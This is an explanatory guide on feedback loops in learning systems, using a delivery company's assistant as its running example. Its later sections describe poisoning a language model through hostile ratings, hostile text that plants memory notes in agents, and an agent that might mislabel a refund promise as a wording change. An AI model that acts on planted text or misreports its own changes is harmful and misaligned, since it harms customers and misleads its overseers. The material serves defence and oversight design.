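- A small change in the weights causes only a limited change in the data. The distance between two data distributions is at most ε times the distance between the weights that produced them. They measure the first distance by how far, on average, one would have to move the records to turn one distribution into the other.
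- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere and has one clear minimum.
- The loss is smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the weights or the data.

For the squared loss in the pick-up example, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. If the spread around the average stays the same, ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a language model will settle. It may still settle, and the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites work in which neural networks reached a stable point.

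### Stable is not the same as best

A stable model has the lowest error on the data it produces, but another model might produce data that is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same numbers could describe customers. Without influence, 70% of households and 30% of offices would choose evening delivery. The assistant gives evening delivery more prominence when it predicts that a higher share will choose it. For each percentage point the prediction is above or below 50%, the actual share rises or falls by 0.2 points.

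The stable predictions, 75% for households and 25% for offices, are exactly right. Their average squared error is still 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 because individual choices vary. If the model instead predicts 83% for households and 17% for offices, the actual shares are about 77% and 23%. These predictions are too extreme, but their average squared error is only 0.183 because customers within each group now make more similar choices. "Best" here means the lowest prediction error, which the product can achieve by making people more predictable. Prediction error doesn't measure whether customers got the delivery time that suited them.

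A model that retraining no longer changes is close to the best model if it has little influence on its data and the loss meets some further conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a simple example with stronger influence, in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error. A company therefore can't assume its model is good just because it has stopped changing.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

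Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In their simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B, and the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, the program adds a ball of that area's colour. It adds nothing for the other area that day, even if crimes happen there.

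If areas A and B have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck, so the program never learns that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the program eventually sends every patrol to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send only 52% there.

The researchers also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 past records and another had 7, but estimates of drug use suggested 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the second area should have received 39% of patrols. When the program learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it ended up sending all patrols to the first area. Giving equal weight to crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

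Their remedy is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the program keeps a crime found in A with probability 0.1 and one found in B with probability 0.9. If both areas have a crime rate of 10%, 100 days of patrols would produce an average of nine records from A and one from B. After the correction, each area contributes an average of 0.9 records. In the simulations, patrol shares then moved towards the correct values. However, the remedy assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

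In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers where past crime was high. Both developed feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might reverse the result. In some cases the software sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies, which suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

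Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomised field trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when analysts chose the patrol areas and days when an algorithm did. But the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after the algorithm had learned from its own results for a long time.

### Hospital warnings that hide their own success

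As with the bedside alarm, successful warnings can look like false alarms in the records, and a model retrained on those records may stop giving them. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients share a pattern of test results, and 40 would die without extra treatment. The model predicts a 40% risk. Doctors give extra treatment to everyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%, and only 20 die. The next version trains on those records and predicts a 20% risk, so doctors get no warning about the next 100 such patients, and 40 die. The version after that predicts 40% again, and the prediction will keep alternating with each retraining for as long as doctors follow the rule.

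Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how well treatment worked and how often clinicians acted on a warning. To compare models fairly, they set each one to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured specificity, the share of other patients who correctly got no warning.

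| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model that predicts death, once, after use | Its specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Build a model that predicts death after the hospital has used one for kidney injury | Its specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Use both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Successful treatment makes dangerous test results look harmless in the records. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the hospital must warn about more patients who would have survived anyway. If specificity starts at 80% and the first row shows relative falls in specificity, false alarms among 900 such patients would rise from 180 to about 245–460.

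The second scenario shows that a hospital can damage a model without retraining it. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so using the older model changes the data for a new one that predicts a different outcome. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. But they only simulated the effects of treatment, and hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a warning or how much it will help.

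Scotland's health service has a score that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that family doctors could see the old version's scores and act on them while researchers were building the new version, so the new version's training data may reflect those actions.

Retraining can still be worthwhile. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on emergency-department data from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model scored the admitted patient higher in 87.5% of random pairs of one admitted patient and one who was not. Retraining twice a year raised this to 89.3%. The model's predictions apparently played no part in those patients' care, so the test shows the benefit of keeping up with outside changes but not the drawback that Vaid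 and colleagues simulated.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also harm patients without losing accuracy. If doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor predicted outlook, more of those patients may die, which makes the prediction look right. Conversely, a model may become worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients because doctors acted on its warnings and saved many of the high-risk ones. The hospital therefore has to measure patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

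### Recommendations that favour earlier winners

Recommenders face the same problem as the delivery company's list, because people mostly choose from what they see. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a video platform that gives more prominence to videos with a higher predicted watch time. In his model, the average watch time for a video is

s + βθ

where s is a part that doesn't depend on the platform, such as the video's quality, θ is the predicted watch time and β is the strength of the platform's influence.

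Suppose β is 0.9, and s is 0.6 minutes for video A and 0.4 for video B. A is better, but B was on the front page at launch, so the platform starts with predictions of three minutes for A and six for B. Retraining gradually moves the predictions toward their stable values of six minutes for A and four for B. But A overtakes B only at the ninth retraining, so if the platform retrains weekly, viewers see more of the worse video for about two months.

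Hardt concludes that retraining can eventually rank items by quality, even if a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality. Earlier theory mostly covered cases where the platform had little influence.

This requires every item to keep appearing. If the platform stops showing videos whose prediction is below four minutes, A never gets the views that would correct its prediction, and viewers' choices narrow to the early winners. The quality signal also has to stay reasonably steady. If people come to like B because they see it every day, s changes, and the log alone can't show whether viewers' tastes shifted or B just had a better position. Hardt's results are mathematical, so they explain how a recommender could narrow or shift choices, but they don't measure how much real ones do.

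### Petrol stations that react to each other

When several companies use learning systems, each one's decisions become part of the others' data. Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each earn €80 a day by selling 1,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents a litre. If one cuts its price by a cent and the other doesn't react, the first might sell 1,300 litres and earn €91. If the other's software matches the cut within minutes, the first still sells 1,000 litres and earns only €70. Its software then learns from accurate records that price cuts reduce its profit. Both stations could keep prices high without any agreement between their owners.

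Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for such effects at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing. Stations that choose to adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that influences whether the station adopts but that they assume doesn't otherwise affect its margins.

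In a 2021 version of their study, Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. An early version looked at areas with exactly two stations, where margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. If the software had simply cut costs or predicted demand better, a single adopter should probably have gained something too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition.

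The data do not show that anyone intended this result, because the researchers inferred adoption from prices and could not see what the software was programmed to do or what the owners wanted from it. The programs may have learned that price cuts are unprofitable, or the owners may have chosen settings that discouraged cuts. A shared software supplier could also coordinate its customers' prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who worked on the study, discuss this possibility in an article with the same title. In their summary of the evidence, they say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

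### Keeping a comparison group

The most direct way to measure a product's influence is to keep some users away from the product or randomise its choices for them. The delivery company could show 5% of customers the two delivery options in random order. If 2,000 customers a day use the list, this group would gain 100 customers a day, and after ten days the company could estimate their preference to within about three percentage points. A locker share near 50% in this group, compared with 70% elsewhere, would show that the order of the list causes the difference.

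The company can use random exploration to learn about untried replies, and this may last only one conversation. But a comparison group should keep the same customers for months, because habits change slowly. The company can also train on this group's choices, which its usual list has influenced much less.

The groups being compared must not affect each other. If the assistant sends so many people to lockers that the lockers fill up, customers in the comparison group will find them full too. A petrol station without pricing software still reacts to a neighbour that has it, so researchers would need to compare whole towns, not individual stations.

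In medicine, keeping a comparison group may mean withholding a useful warning for some patients. In the invented hospital, detecting a fall in deaths from 40% to 20% with 80% power takes about 80 patients in each group. If the warning has that effect, the group without it would have about 16 more deaths. Such a trial is defensible only while doctors don't know whether the warning helps, and an independent committee should be able to stop it early. Once there is good evidence of a benefit, the hospital can't go on withholding the warning just to keep its training data clean.

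Before the first release, the hospital can run the model without showing staff its predictions and compare them with what happens under usual care. If it can't equip every ward at once, it can choose the order at random and compare early wards with later ones. After the release, it can compare two ways of presenting a warning when doctors consider both acceptable.

Models can also change faster than trials can evaluate them. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a randomised trial typically takes a year or more, by which time the hospital may have replaced the model. A trial of the old version doesn't establish whether the new one helps.

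### Recording and modelling the product's effect

If a comparison group isn't possible, the product should at least record its own interventions. For each warning, the hospital needs to store the model version, the predicted risk, whether a doctor saw the warning and what treatment followed. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that Vaid and colleagues want health systems to track everyone affected by a prediction. They also recommend that developers simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it there, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

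Deleting the affected patients from the training data would also bias it, because the remaining high-risk patients would mostly be those whose doctors ignored the warning, perhaps after seeing that the patient was recovering. The hospital can instead use the records to estimate what would have happened without treatment, but this requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If 20% of treated patients died and trials show that the treatment halves deaths, the untreated risk was about 40%. If the treatment actually prevents only a third of deaths, the untreated risk was about 30%.

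Hardt shows that a company can sometimes estimate a model's influence from two retrainings. In the pick-up example, the first three predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5. They rise by 5 and then by 2.5, so the influence is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The part that doesn't depend on the prediction is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the stable value is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The company could then set the prediction to 20 without further retraining.

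Hardt warns that this method fails when the environment changes between rounds, and even a holiday can distort the result. If a holiday brings two extra customers an hour during the second round, the third prediction becomes 19.5. The estimated influence is then 4.5/5 = 0.9, and the estimated stable value is 60. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect drift caused by a model's own predictions, which would help a company decide when such a correction is appropriate.

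### Slowing the loop down

Retraining less often gives people more time to notice a problem, but it doesn't change the loop's eventual outcome. Moving only part of the way towards each new prediction can help if the model overreacts. Suppose a traffic app recommends a route, drivers crowd onto it and the app then sends everyone elsewhere. If the response has a slope of −1.2, full retraining makes each swing 20% larger than the last, while moving halfway reduces each swing to a tenth of the previous one. But at the pick-up point with a slope of +1.2, moving halfway only slows the growth from 20% to 10% per round.

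A penalty on large predictions can control that growth. Hardt adds δθ² to the squared loss, which changes the update to

θₜ₊₁ = (10 + 1.2θₜ)/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 33.3. At that prediction, 50 customers an hour come, so the model is stable but badly wrong. Hardt notes that this kind of penalty preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. That may be enough for ranking videos, but the delivery company needs the actual number of customers to plan its staffing.

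A penalty can't solve the problem in the invented hospital, where the outcome jumps as soon as the predicted risk reaches 30%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a random mix of models can be stable however people respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that finds such a mix with far fewer releases if the loss is convex. The number of releases still grows with the number of weights, so the method would be impractical for a language model with billions of weights.

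Even a stable mix may be unacceptable. In the hospital, one version could predict a risk of 30% and another just under 30%, with each used for half the patients. Doctors would treat half of them, and the overall death rate would be 30%, almost exactly as both versions predict. Retraining would then change nothing, but 30 out of 100 patients would die, compared with 20 if doctors treated them all.

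For a language model that trains on its own replies, the best protection is new data from outside the loop. In Hardt's model, if each round uses 10% fresh human writing and 90% text from the latest version, the gap between the language model and the human writing shrinks by 10% per round, reaching a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If the company instead keeps all the old generated text in a growing pool, the same improvement takes roughly ten billion rounds. These figures assume unlimited data and perfect training, but they give the delivery company a good reason to label the replies its staff wrote and remove the assistant's old replies from the training data.

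## Guarding against hostile input and protecting users' data

A product that learns from anyone can also learn from people who want it to behave badly. A competitor might rate the delivery assistant's good answers down, and a fraudster might try to teach it that refunds need no proof. Both can do this without breaking into the company's servers, because the learning loop collects whatever they type or click.

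Suppose an attacker opens 50 accounts, and each has one conversation a day and rates it. Honest customers have 10,000 conversations a day and leave 200 ratings, so the hostile accounts supply 20% of the ratings but only about 0.5% of the conversations, too few to notice in the traffic figures. Their share of ratings can be much higher on a rare subject. Customs questions get about two honest ratings a day, so if all 50 accounts ask about customs, they supply 96% of the ratings on that subject.

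Data poisoning can use ratings, examples or memory notes, which differ in reach and persistence:

| Hostile input | Reach | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| False ratings | Everyone, once the company trains on them | Until the company retrains without them or restores an earlier version |
| False examples, such as invented corrections or staged conversations | Everyone who gets the trained model or shared instruction | Until someone finds the example and removes what the company built on it |
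| Planted memory notes | Usually one customer, or everyone if the memory is shared | From the next conversation until someone deletes the note and its copies |

Attackers can use false ratings only to reinforce things the model already says sometimes, but they can use false training examples to introduce new content. They can also plant notes that affect the model's output without any training.

### How much Tay learned

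The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was supposed to chat like a 19-year-old American and improve with conversation. Within hours it was posting racist messages and praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts.

Many of Tay's worst posts were messages that users had asked it to repeat, though people often describe it as a machine that learned hatred from its users. Fortune (2016) reported the next day that this repeat function was at least part of the problem. Some offensive posts weren't repeats, and an article in the AI Incident Database argues that Tay also absorbed users' language and repeated it unprompted. The article's example is a reply that mentioned Hitler when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. But Tay might have assembled that reply from text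 it had before its release.

Microsoft said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in its chatbot Tay, but it didn't say how many of Tay's posts repeated users' words and how many resulted from learning. Tay is therefore poor evidence of how easily users can retrain a model.

### Changing a model for everyone with ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the replies, as any user can. The model wrote every reply, so the attacker used prompts that led it to give a false answer some of the time, and upvoted that answer whenever it appeared.

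The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small, openly available model, on 2,000 rated replies. Ten per cent were hostile, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time in a test with two possible answers. After training, it chose the false claim 51% of the time, or 65% if the hostile prompts had included the question that the attacker was targeting. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that ran only standard tests would have missed the problem.

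The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. When 100 hostile ratings were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose false financial news in 73% of tests, compared with 34% when there were no hostile ratings. The 50 accounts at the delivery company could supply 100 ratings in two days.

Honest ratings probably did so little to weaken the attack because they were about other subjects and didn't train the model against the false claim. In a real product, honest customers would also rate answers to the question under attack if it was a common one. The delivery company has plenty of honest ratings for answers about where parcels are, but very few for answers about customs.

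The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. On invented animals and false news, the model mostly gave the answers it had given before training. In an early trial where 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where 60% of the programs the model wrote contained the weakness the attacker had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact.

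They also tried direct preference optimisation, another common training method. The effect was only 11% in the two-answer test and 5% in written answers, though they call these results comparable to the first method's. The experiments used small models without the safeguards a commercial provider may have, so they don't show that a few hundred votes could change ChatGPT.

### Notes planted in memory

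An assistant can save a false note to memory just by reading a web page, email or document. If any of the text is addressed to the assistant, the memory program may store it as though the user had said it.

A link can also plant a note if clicking it opens the assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found companies using such links for advertising. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies. The links typically sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, but they also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products. Microsoft didn't measure how many attempts left a lasting note, and says it could no longer reproduce several previously reported cases.

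Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured what happens after an agent reads hostile text during its work. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. It began each task with an empty prompt, apart from the request and whatever its memory returned. The hostile text appeared once, normally in a document or message that the agent read during the first task. The researchers then counted the later tasks in which the agent did what the text wanted. The ranges below cover five memory systems:

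| Test | Later tasks affected | Sequences with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hostile text, one kind of task | 8%–21% | 15%–46% |
| Text refined against each memory system, one kind of task | 9%–46% | 30%–71% |
| Mixed tasks after about 50 harmless conversations | 0%–5% | 0%–45% |

A full memory makes the attack less effective because the planted note competes with harmless ones. But the sequences in the last row averaged 22 tasks, so even a note that rarely affects a task can affect many sequences.

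Four of the five systems stored the simple text in nearly every run. The fifth, which extracts separate facts from a conversation, stored it in 61% of runs. When the agent retrieved it from memory, it acted on the text less than a quarter of the time. With the refined text, however, all five systems had a higher rate of harmful behaviour in later tasks than in the task where the agent first read it. A company that checks only the conversation in which strange text arrives would therefore miss much of the harm.

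A planted note could also lead to more notes like it. If an agent follows one and forwards an invoice, the memory program may record the forwarding as normal practice. Deleting the original note would then leave a second one with the same effect.

### What each defence costs

Filters that look for hostile text help, but they aren't reliable enough to use alone. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters applied before storage work much less well against indirect attacks, such as notes that do harm only in combination or in a particular situation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against hostile instructions only partly cover memory attacks. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences reduced how many false notes were stored but were unreliable across models and against attackers who adapted. The delivery company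 therefore needs limits that still work when a filter misses something.

The company could count one rating per account per day. That stops one account from voting 500 times, but an attacker could still vote once from each of 50 accounts. If the company counts only ratings linked to a real shipment, and a shipment costs €5, those 50 votes would cost the attacker €250 a day. However, the daily limit would give a shop that sends 300 parcels a day the same vote as someone who sends one, and the shipment rule would exclude people who ask a question before their first shipment.

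Trust weighting gives some ratings more influence than others. Suppose the company counts a rating from a new account as one tenth of a normal one, and 60 of the 200 honest ratings also come from new accounts. The honest ratings then count as 140 + 6 = 146 and the 50 hostile ones as 5, so the attacker's share falls from 20% to about 3%. An attacker can get around this by opening accounts early and waiting. The weighting also reduces the influence of new customers, who may be the first to notice that the company's instructions are confusing.

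Quarantine holds new feedback until it is older or has independent support. A two-week wait would give the company time to see whether parcels arrived and whether many of the accounts behind a lesson were opened on the same day. It would also delay good lessons. The missing customs code produced 60 complaints a week, so waiting two weeks to fix it would mean about 120 more. Staff should be able to release an urgent lesson early after checking it themselves.

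Keeping a separate memory for each customer limits how many people a planted note or an honest mistake can affect. Program code should determine whose notes the assistant can search, because hostile text can trick a model into searching another customer's notes. The disadvantage of separate memories is that ten employees of one business may each have to tell the assistant about the same loading bay. The company can let them share a memory, but a planted note could then affect all ten.

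The company should also record where each lesson came from, including the account, the conversation, any document the assistant was reading and any older notes it used. Staff can then trace the copies of a planted note, and after a rollback they can keep the attacker's ratings out of the next round of training. These records take up storage and engineers' time. They also link lessons to particular people, which creates a privacy risk.

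### When honest customers look like attackers

Outlier checks flag unusual patterns, such as a burst of similar complaints or accounts that rate only one subject. But honest people can produce the same patterns. If a port closes, hundreds of customers may send nearly identical complaints within an hour.

Small groups are especially likely to lose their feedback this way, and a filter's good overall results can hide the loss. Suppose a filter discards 45 of the 50 hostile ratings and only 10 of the 200 honest ones, or 5%. Ten of the honest ratings come from Portuguese speakers, who complain about a bad translation that nobody else sees, and the filter discards six of them. It has removed 60% of that group's feedback and only about 2% of everyone else's (4 of 190). The assistant will go on using the bad translation, and customers will appear happy with it in the ratings that remain.

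The company should therefore measure how much feedback it discards in each language and customer group, and have staff read a random sample of it. Outside evidence can often show whether feedback is accurate. For example, parcel scans show whether a port has really stopped moving parcels, and a Portuguese speaker can read the translation. A rule that discards ratings just because they disagree with the majority would be worse than no filter for anyone with unusual needs.

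### What users have agreed to

Even honest users may not want a product to learn from them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off. Google did the same with adults' conversations in its Gemini app. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether to allow training, with permission switched on by default. For those who left it on, Anthropic extended the storage period from 30 days to five years. By default, none of the three companies trained on paying business customers' data. Providers often revise these terms, so a company should check the current ones before it sends customers' messages to a provider.

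Rating a reply can also override a user's choice to opt out of training, which few users are likely to expect. OpenAI warned that it might still train on a whole conversation if someone who had opted out gave feedback on one of the replies.

The delivery company has to make the same choice for its own learning loop. If it asks first and 10% of customers agree, it can train on about 6,000 handovers a month instead of 60,000, and those customers may differ from the rest. If it makes training the default, it keeps most of the data, but many customers won't know their data is being used. It could reasonably count results such as returned parcels for everyone and train on the text of conversations only with permission. Even when a sender gives permission, the text may include the address and door code of a recipient who hasn't.

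### Text that a model can repeat

Training on conversations is riskier than counting their results because a model can memorise text and reproduce it. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, a group that included Carlini spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages. Removing duplicates helps because models memorise repeated text most easily, but they sometimes memorise text that appears in only one document.

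Removing personal details before training reduces the risk further. If each of the 60,000 monthly handovers contains one address and a program finds 99% of the addresses, 600 remain each month. Removing too much also makes the data less useful, because an assistant can't learn to correct a wrong postcode from conversations in which every postcode is blank.

The company can test for memorisation by putting an invented secret, such as a six-digit door code, into the training data. Afterwards, it ranks all the possible codes by the probability the model gives them and calculates

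exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

where N is the number of possible codes. If the invented code comes first out of a million, its exposure is about 20, which means that the model has memorised it. If it comes in the middle, the exposure is 1, which is what chance alone would typically produce. The test covers only secrets like the invented one, so a low score for door codes doesn't prove that addresses are safe.

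Information can also pass to a competitor even if nobody can extract any text of the original conversations from the model. Suppose the firm that supplies the delivery company's assistant also supplies a rival courier, and trains one model for both. The delivery company's staff spend weeks correcting answers about a port that rejects handwritten forms. After the next training round, the rival's assistant gives the right advice too, so the rival benefits from work it didn't pay for.

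Separate memories and adapters for each client prevent this, but the product then learns slowly for a client with only 20 handovers a day. A contract could let the supplier share general skills across clients and keep client-specific knowledge separate. The boundary is hard to draw, since knowing how to fill in a customs form correctly could count as either.

### Why deleting a record isn't enough

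If a customer asks the company to delete a conversation, staff can remove it from the log, but the weights that the company trained on it stay the same. For example, the click predictor from the discussion of retraining started with a weight of 0. The weight rose to 0.05 after one customer clicked, then fell to about −0.001 when the next customer didn't. Deleting the first customer's click from the log doesn't change the weight, which would be −0.05 if the program had never been trained on that click.

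Subtracting the first step afterwards gives about −0.051, which is close but not exact, because the second step depended on the weight the first had produced. A language model has billions of weights and goes through thousands of steps, each depending on the earlier ones, so engineers can't just subtract one person's contribution.

Retraining from the original model without the deleted record removes that record's effect. The company could do this as part of its monthly retraining, though it would also have to delete older checkpoints and any notes, test cases and copies that contain the conversation. For large models, full retraining costs too much to repeat for every request. The company could instead split the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. It would then have to retrain only one of the 20 after a deletion, but each model would learn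 from much less data. Faster methods adjust the finished weights to suppress what the model learned from a record. These can stop the model from giving an answer without removing all trace of it, so the company would need to test whether the model can still reveal the information.

### Learning from phones without collecting the text

Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering everyone's text in one place. Google uses it to suggest the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. A phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on what its owner has typed and sends back only the change in the weights. Google's servers average the changes from thousands of phones and send out the updated model for the next round.

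Federated learning doesn't guarantee privacy on its own, because a change in the weights can reveal something about the text behind it. Google therefore adds differential privacy, which limits how much any one person can affect the result. In simplified form, each round computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (1/n) × [Σ clip(Δᵢ) + noise]

where θ is the model's weights, n is the number of phones and Δᵢ is the change from phone i. The clip function shrinks any change that is larger than a fixed limit, so no phone can contribute too much. The random noise then hides whether a particular phone took part at all.

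A training method M is differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The privacy parameter ε limits how much more likely one person's data can make a result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

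In 2022, Google announced a Spanish next-word model with a privacy parameter of ρ = 0.81. This ρ belongs to a related definition, and a standard formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is about 9.4, so one person's data could in theory make a result more than 12,000 times as likely. This is an upper limit for the worst case, in which an attacker knows everyone else's data, and a real attacker would normally learn far less. In 2023, Google reported more than 20 keyboard models with ρ between 0.2 and 2, which the same formula converts to ε between about 4.5 and 15.6. These figures are evidence of a real but loose limit on how much one person's data can affect a result.

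The keyboard suits this method because Google can draw on a huge number of phones. Hiding one person takes the same amount of noise with 100 participants as with 5,000, but with 100 the noise affects the average 50 times as much. Noise can also hide rare lessons. If only three customers report that a port rejects handwritten forms, noise strong enough to hide each customer may also hide the port's new rule.

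Privacy also makes poisoning harder to detect. If the text stays on people's phones, the company's staff can't read it to check whether a group of accounts is supplying false data. Clipping limits how much each phone's update can change the model, but updates from 50 hostile phones can still add up if they all change it in the same way.

Federated learning would help the delivery company little, because the conversations are already on its servers for staff to read when they take over. The company should delete that text once it is no longer needed by staff or for triage, and train only on checked conversations with the personal details removed. When a lesson about the port's rule rests on three customers' reports, a member of staff can confirm the rule and add it to the assistant's instructions, without training a model on anyone's conversation.

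## Deciding who approves a change, and what the law requires

The delivery company can handle changes to its assistant in four ways. Its staff can write every change themselves. They can let an agent propose changes and decide on each one. They can approve limits in advance, such as a permitted range for a setting, and let software make any change within them. Or they can let software change the assistant with no review.

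The choice depends on how much harm a wrong change could do, how many customers it would reach and whether a rollback could undo it. A rough estimate of the possible loss is

loss = n × p × c × t

where n is the number of conversations the change affects each day, p is the share that go wrong, c is the cost of each failure and t is the number of days until someone reverses the change. Suppose a new greeting leads an extra 1% of the 10,000 daily customers to ask for a person, at €4 each. That costs €400 a day, and staff would probably notice the 100 extra handovers within two days, so the loss is about €800. If a higher refund limit leads to 50 unjustified refunds a day of €200 each, the company loses €10,000 a day. Customers like the refunds, so nobody may notice until the weekly accounts, after a loss of €70,000.

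| Change | Harm if it is wrong | Reach | Can a rollback undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note that a customer prefers Portuguese | Annoyance | One customer | Yes | No review |
| The wording of a greeting | Confusion, extra handovers | Everyone | Yes | Automatic within limits |
| The chance of error at which the assistant hands over a tracking question | Wrong answers or longer queues | Everyone with a tracking question | Mostly | Automatic between 8% and 12% |
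| A new customs instruction | Returned parcels | About 100 customers a day | Not for parcels already sent back | People approve each change |
| The refund limit | Lost money, fraud | Everyone who asks for a refund | Not for money already paid | People make each change |
| Safety refusals, such as refusing to redirect a parcel without an identity check | Stolen parcels, exposed addresses | Everyone | No | People make each change |

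Refund limits and safety refusals change only a few times a year, so writing them by hand takes little time. Writing them by hand also makes staff ask whether any change is needed, whereas a reviewer who receives a proposal to raise the refund limit to €300 may only consider whether €300 is too much.

A program should choose how a change gets approved, based on which file or setting the change affects. If the agent that proposes changes also classifies them, it could label a promise of refunds as a wording change. Even an honest classification can be wrong, because a friendly sentence such as "we'll always make it right" may lead the assistant to approve more refunds. This is another reason to keep the refund limit in the refund tool's code.

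Limiting the size of each change doesn't always limit their combined effect. The handover threshold can't leave its range however often it is changed, but a rule that allows one new sentence per edit would let a hundred edits rewrite the instructions. Comparing the current text with the anchor version once a month would show how far it has moved.

### How much people can review

Reviewers may not have time to check every change, even if that seems the safest policy. If the learning loop proposes 40 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, the day's review takes 13 hours and 20 minutes. One person who can concentrate on this for six hours a day gets through 18 proposals, so the queue grows by 22 every day. To keep up, the reviewer would have to decide on each one in nine minutes.

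In a hypothetical example, four of the 40 changes proposed each day are harmful. A 20-minute review catches 80% of them, and a nine-minute review catches half. Over 30 days, the reviewers who take 20 minutes per change let through about 24 harmful changes, and the one who takes nine minutes lets through 60. A person would have approved all 60, which could make colleagues less likely to question them.

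Reviewers may also miss a larger share of bad changes as bad changes become rarer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a proposed instruction is a different task, but someone who has approved 200 good changes in a row probably checks the next one less carefully.

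The company can measure how often reviewers catch faulty proposals by deliberately adding a few to the queue and, before release, removing any that reviewers approve. If the reviewers catch 14 out of 20, the true rate is probably between 46% and 88%. That range is wide, but it is better evidence than the number of approvals.

Sending reviewers fewer proposals also helps. Suppose automatic tests reject 20 of the day's 40 proposals and another 12 fall within approved limits. Reviewing the remaining eight takes two hours and 40 minutes. Staff should still read a sample of the other 32, because a faulty test can reject good changes and a badly chosen limit can let through bad ones.

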